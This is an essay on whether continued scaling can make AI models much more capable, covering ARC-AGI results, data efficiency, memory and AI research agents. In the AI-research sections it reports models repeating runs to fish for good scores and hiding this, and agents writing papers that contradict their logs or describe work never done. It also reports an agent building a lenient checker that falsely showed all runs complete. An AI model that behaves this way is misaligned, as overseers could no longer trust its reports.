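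Prices also fall quickly for abilities that models already have. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score drops about five- to tenfold a year, although many of the highest scores came from more expensive models. Epoch AI gives a similar figure. On the FrontierMath benchmark, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to reach 27 percent in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 used about 5 million to reach the same score that December. After adjusting for the price per token, the cost fell by about two thirds in eight months. Epoch AI warns that small, cheap models may do better on benchmarks than in real use, so the price of equally good work may be falling more slowly.

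### What another tenfold increase could add

Suppose the next generation gets ten times the RL compute and uses ten times as many tokens per answer. If Ord's rates from the AIME charts still held, and the two gains were independent, the odds of success would rise eightfold:

| Success rate now | Success rate with eight times the odds |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 30% |
| 20% | 67% |
| 50% | 89% |
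| 90% | 98.6% |

This estimate is probably too high for most work. Part of the gain from RL comes from teaching models to give longer answers, so the calculation may count some of the improvement twice. AIME problems also suit this kind of training well because they have short answers that a program can check. The largest practical gains would be on tasks that current models sometimes complete. A model that now completes a task once in 1,000 attempts would still fail more than 99 percent of the time.

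Falling prices could offset most of the added cost of longer answers within a year or so. Where a model costs 3 percent as much as a person, some customers could also pay ten times as much per task and still save money, but a second tenfold increase would make the model more expensive than the person. More RL is harder to finance. If RL already accounts for half of a company's training compute, two more tenfold increases in RL would make total training compute about 50 times as large.

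## Learning from few examples and doing work that cannot be checked

Reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a company can generate by the thousand and score with a program. Much paid work offers only a few examples or can't be scored this way. A new employee picks up a firm's habits from a handful of cases, and no program can score how promising a research question is. A model that was several times smarter in general would have to learn from little material, remember what it learned, and do good work without a score to check it against.

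### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can buy almost any level of skill with enough practice data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. His full formula is long, but for a single task it comes down to roughly

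efficiency = generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant knowledge a system has before it starts a task, and experience is the information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty measures how much the test situations differ from the ones the system practised on. If two people start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at chess, but one needs a tenth as many games, that person has learned far more efficiently.

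This definition could give "several times smarter" a clear meaning, because amounts of information have a true zero. A model that reached the same skill with a third of the prior knowledge and experience would be three times as efficient. But benchmarks can only approximate these amounts, because Chollet defines them by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given result, and no general method can find that program.

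### From coloured grids to games without instructions

Chollet's own approximation is the set of visual puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured input and output grids that follow an unstated rule. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input grid.

In one of the public puzzles, the input is a three-by-three grid with some cells coloured and the rest black. The output is a nine-by-nine grid made of nine blocks, each the size of the input. Each block that matches a coloured input cell contains a copy of the whole input, and the other blocks are black. For example, if only the top-left and centre cells are coloured, the output has copies of the input in its top-left and centre blocks. The rules vary between puzzles but rely only on simple ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, so knowing more facts shouldn't help much.

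ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has the same format as ARC-AGI-1 but is harder for AI. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of turn-based games without instructions. In one game, the player must get through a maze with guards and moving patrols, and can learn the rules and the goal only by trying things. An AI's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

The early ARC-AGI-1 scores in the table come from *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, and the November 2026 scores come from *Results*. ARC Prize, which runs the tests and an annual contest, published both. Its technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives the first contest score, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the second.

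| Date | System | Test | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | ARC-AGI-1 | 0% | |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | ARC-AGI-1 | 5% | |
| December 2024 | o3 | ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7% | within a $10,000 limit |
| December 2024 | o3 with 172 times the compute | ARC-AGI-1 | 87.5% | |
| November 2025 | Best contest entry | ARC-AGI-2 | 24% | $0.20 per task |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% | |
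| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard software | ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% | $26,098 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's memory features | ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | ARC-AGI-1 | 98.5% | |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | ARC-AGI-2 | 95.8% | |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2, OpenAI's memory features | ARC-AGI-3 | 100% | |
| December 2026 | Best contest entry | ARC-AGI-2 | 91.25% | |

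Opus 4.6 had the best score when ARC-AGI-3 came out, according to R&D World. Within six months, the top score rose from 0.5 to 99.9 percent.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the model with about 500 members of the public. With OpenAI's memory features and the highest reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing more actions than people even after they could win. However, Astra's best run cost enough to pay the human testers for more than a thousand finished games, at about $12.78 for each game they tried and $5 more for each one they finished.

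Within a game, Astra learns from less experience than most people do. But Chollet's definition also includes what a system starts with, which the action count doesn't measure. Astra starts with everything it learned from its training text and from reinforcement learning. Developers can also train a model for the test's format. OpenAI trained o3 on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and anyone could write thousands of training games like the 25 that ARC Prize has published. ARC Prize calls Astra's result a step change but doesn't claim it amounts to human-level general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

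### Trillions of words and a childhood

By a common estimate, a child hears between two and seven million words a year, or roughly 26 to 91 million by the age of thirteen. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, or around 11 trillion words, which is between 120,000 and 430,000 times as many as a child hears by that age.

The ratio overstates the difference in efficiency, because the model learns much more than a thirteen-year-old knows, including dozens of languages, programming and law. The child also learns from sight, touch and other people's reactions. Still, a model that needs so much text will probably be weakest where text is scarce, such as in a new branch of science or a company's undocumented procedures.

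The need for so much data doesn't seem to come from the transformer alone. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes training a small transformer from random parameters, with no language training, for an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. The training data was about a thousand ARC puzzles, including the example pairs from the test puzzles but not their answers. The model solved 44 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 test, far more than GPT-4o did in 2024, but only 7 percent of ARC-AGI-2. Vakde says every concept in the ARC-AGI-1 test also appears in the training puzzles, so the network was recombining concepts from its training.

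### Keeping what a task teaches

Suppose a company sorts its invoices by a rule that nobody has written down. An employee pastes ten sorted invoices into a prompt, and the model sorts the eleventh correctly. This is in-context learning, in which the model's parameters stay the same but attention lets it use the ten examples when it sorts the new one. The model can apply the rule only while the examples stay in the text it can read at once, so the rule is lost in the next conversation.

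OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives an idea of how much this kind of memory matters. ARC Prize's standard software deleted a model's private reasoning after every move in a game, and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI instead kept the reasoning and had the model summarise long records. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it wrote only a sixth as much. The parameters were the same in both runs, so the score nearly tripled without any improvement in the model itself. The newest models still depend on such features. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 scores 70.3 percent with the standard software and 100 percent with OpenAI's.

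An AI agent can keep what it learns in written notes. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry, built around an open model, that tests guesses about a game's rules in short bursts of actions. It saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files, which it can read after the original text is gone. Without any training on the test games, it scored 75.56 percent on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard, using one graphics card for nine hours. An agent can also save improvements to its own tools. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI, describes a system called ELITE that raised its score on a programming benchmark from 60.0 to 85.6 percent this way, without changing the underlying model.

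Notes work well for anything that can be put into words. The invoice rule might take one sentence, but an experienced buyer's sense of which suppliers will deliver late is probably harder to write down. Notes also accumulate, and the model has to find the right ones and read them again each time.

Further training can store skills that are hard to describe, because it changes the model's parameters. But the same parameters support many skills, so an adjustment that helps with invoices may damage the model's French. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Developers can reduce it by mixing old training material with the new, or by training a small set of extra parameters and leaving the rest unchanged.

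There is still little evidence that models can manage such updates themselves. Huxiu reports an experiment in which a 27-billion-parameter model edited its own parameters. Its score on mathematics problems it hadn't seen rose by 6.6 percentage points, and it kept improving over eight rounds. Smaller models gained nothing or got worse. The experiment shows that repeated self-editing can improve a narrow skill, but not that a model could learn a job over several months without losing other abilities.

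A company that serves the same parameters to millions of people would also face commercial obstacles if it let every conversation change them. It would need separate versions for different customers, safety tests after each change, and a way to keep one customer's secrets out of another's answers. For now, lasting improvements in a model's parameters mostly have to wait until the company trains a new version. Another large obstacle in the self-improvement research that Huxiu surveys is the cost of checking whether a change helped, which made up 75 to 94 percent of the total cost in one analysis.

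### Research without an answer key

AI already beats specialists at some research tasks whose results a program can measure. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes a method called TTT-Discover, which keeps adjusting a model's parameters while it works on a single problem. In January 2026, the method produced graphics-card code for the protein-modelling system AlphaFold that was more than 15 percent better than the best human versions. The engineers who had set the problem thought the code's strategy was similar to the best human ones but better executed.

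*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test that comes closer to invention. Epoch AI chose a recently published training technique called SDPO, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. It then asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the SDPO paper, to invent a technique that would beat a strong existing method. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

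On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When the researchers compared results after equal training time and excluded the gains from repeated runs, the figure fell to 15 percent. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

Both models reported better results than their methods justified. They repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a good score, and Fable 5 described some of its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5's report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Repeating runs this way raises the reported score even if the method is useless. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will typically be about 1.5 points above the average.

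Newer models did better, but the answer was probably in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, apparently from memory and without crediting the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but stopped after several bad results. No model matched the original paper's score, even with prior exposure to the method, so implementing the idea was difficult as well as coming up with it.

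The comparison is harsh because SDPO is a published success. Most ideas that human researchers try don't work, so a typical researcher with the same chips might not have matched it either. Epoch AI's task also has a numerical score, even if each measurement takes hours of computing, so the result is better evidence about invention than about work that can't be checked.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on research that had no numerical target. They took the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 in model credits and additional computing power to answer each one. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

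The agents did all the engineering without help, and their first ideas closely resembled those of the human researchers. Their later judgement was poor. They dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours because of tests on small or artificial datasets, never fundamentally changed their approach, and finished with more than half of their model credits unspent. They also asked other AI systems to review their drafts. The reviews included many of the objections the human authors later made, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had similar problems.

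Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. A larger test has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten scientists, most from US national laboratories, proposed follow-up studies to 15 of their papers and specified what a good result would have to contain. Nine AI agents each attempted all 15 studies, with no time limit. None of the 135 resulting papers met every condition, and 114 failed the integrity check. Papers commonly reported numbers that contradicted the agent's own records, or described work the agent had never done.

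One agent planned a set of experiments, left four of them out of its schedule, and then wrote a checking program based on the schedule instead of the plan. The program reported that all 41 runs were complete. The researchers read a sample of 64 work records and found this kind of lenient self-checking in 58.

The total of zero understates how well the agents did, because a single missing log file was enough to fail a paper. The more detailed scores differ widely between models. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers and met at least 90 percent of the scientists' conditions for success on four. Claude Opus 4.8 did neither on any paper. Astra was also the judge, which may have helped it, but Opus 5.5 also did much better than Opus 4.8.

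Choosing what to work on may be even harder than doing the work. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) turned 4,760 scientific advances into forecasting questions. GPT-5.4, the newest model tested, picked the correct method behind an advance from four options 79 percent of the time. But when asked whether a described advance would happen by a given date, it was right 49 percent of the time. Answering "no" to every question would have scored 57 percent.

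The second result may reflect the difficulty of the questions as much as the model's ability. GPT-5.4 did barely better on advances published before its training data ended, when it could have known the answer. Some questions differed from the real finding only in a detail, such as whether a drug combination made a painkiller's effect stronger, which scientists might also find hard to predict. The high score on methods is more informative because it suggests that models can often recognise a good approach, although GPT-5.4's own proposals were a much poorer match for the methods researchers eventually used.

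### Whether the present design is enough

Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expect further scaling to overcome such weaknesses. The best evidence for their view is how quickly earlier weaknesses have disappeared. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, notes that METR's task lengths grew from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6. ARC-AGI-3 went from nearly impossible to nearly solved in six months. Companies achieved both gains while still using large models trained first on text and then with reinforcement learning. But programs can grade nearly all of those tasks. The case for scaling would be in doubt if the next two generations received several times as much compute and kept improving on checkable tests, but still produced research that experts rejected.

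Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan think a gap is already growing between what AI can do on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones, as they describe in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). The study of the two rejected papers is some of the best evidence for their position, but Kapoor and Narayanan worked on it and acknowledge that their known views could have influenced it. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, they argue that slow steps limit the whole process. If agents do four fifths of the work of AI research a hundred times as fast, and the remaining fifth takes as long as before, the total time falls to 0.2 + 0.008, or about 21 percent of what it was, so research goes less than five times as fast.

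Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan have good evidence for a gap between AI performance on checkable and open-ended work, but much less that it is growing. Tests of the two kinds of work don't share a scale, and the national-laboratory scores improved quickly from one Claude model to the next. If the researchers who wrote the unpublished papers began to accept new models' work as readily as they accept good human submissions, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan would be wrong about the most important part of their case. ARC Prize plans a related test, ARC-AGI-4, for early 2027, and Faisal says it will concentrate on tasks that require new ideas.

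LeCun thinks the problem is what the models learn to predict. He left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that builds world models. These systems turn what they observe into a compact internal description, predict how that description would change after each possible action, and choose the actions that should lead to their goal. They don't try to predict every word or pixel. LeCun points out that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry two million bytes a second, the child has taken in about 115 trillion bytes, roughly twice as much as in 15 trillion tokens of text. On this view, children learn from a different kind of data than language models do, not from less of it.

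LeCun's best experimental evidence is V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025. After training on more than a million hours of video and then only 62 hours of robot recordings, it could guide robot arms to pick up and place objects in laboratories it had no data from. It is also built from transformers, so the disagreement is more about the training goal than the network design.

GPT-6 Astra's notes are awkward for LeCun because they show that Astra, whose training began with predicting text, built working models of unfamiliar games. The notes describe each game as a set of objects and rules, which Astra uses to plan its moves. LeCun could fairly reply that grid games, where the same action always has the same effect, are much simpler than a kitchen. His case would look weak if a model trained mainly on text learned to handle unfamiliar objects with as little robot practice as V-JEPA 2 needed.

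Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, believes that AI needs a new idea about learning. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that the age of scaling was giving way to an age of research, because models generalise much worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and beats everyone, but will probably have a less successful career than a student who does well after 100 hours. He also noted that teenagers learn to drive in about ten hours.

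The contrast between this year's proofs and the rejected research papers fits Sutskever's description well. His timing looks worse, since OpenAI's prediction loss began to fall unusually fast within months of the interview, probably in large part because of larger training runs. He may still be right that scaling alone won't produce a model that learns as people do. To refute him, a company would have to use today's methods and more compute to train a model that, after a month in an unfamiliar office, was as useful as a person hired on the same day.
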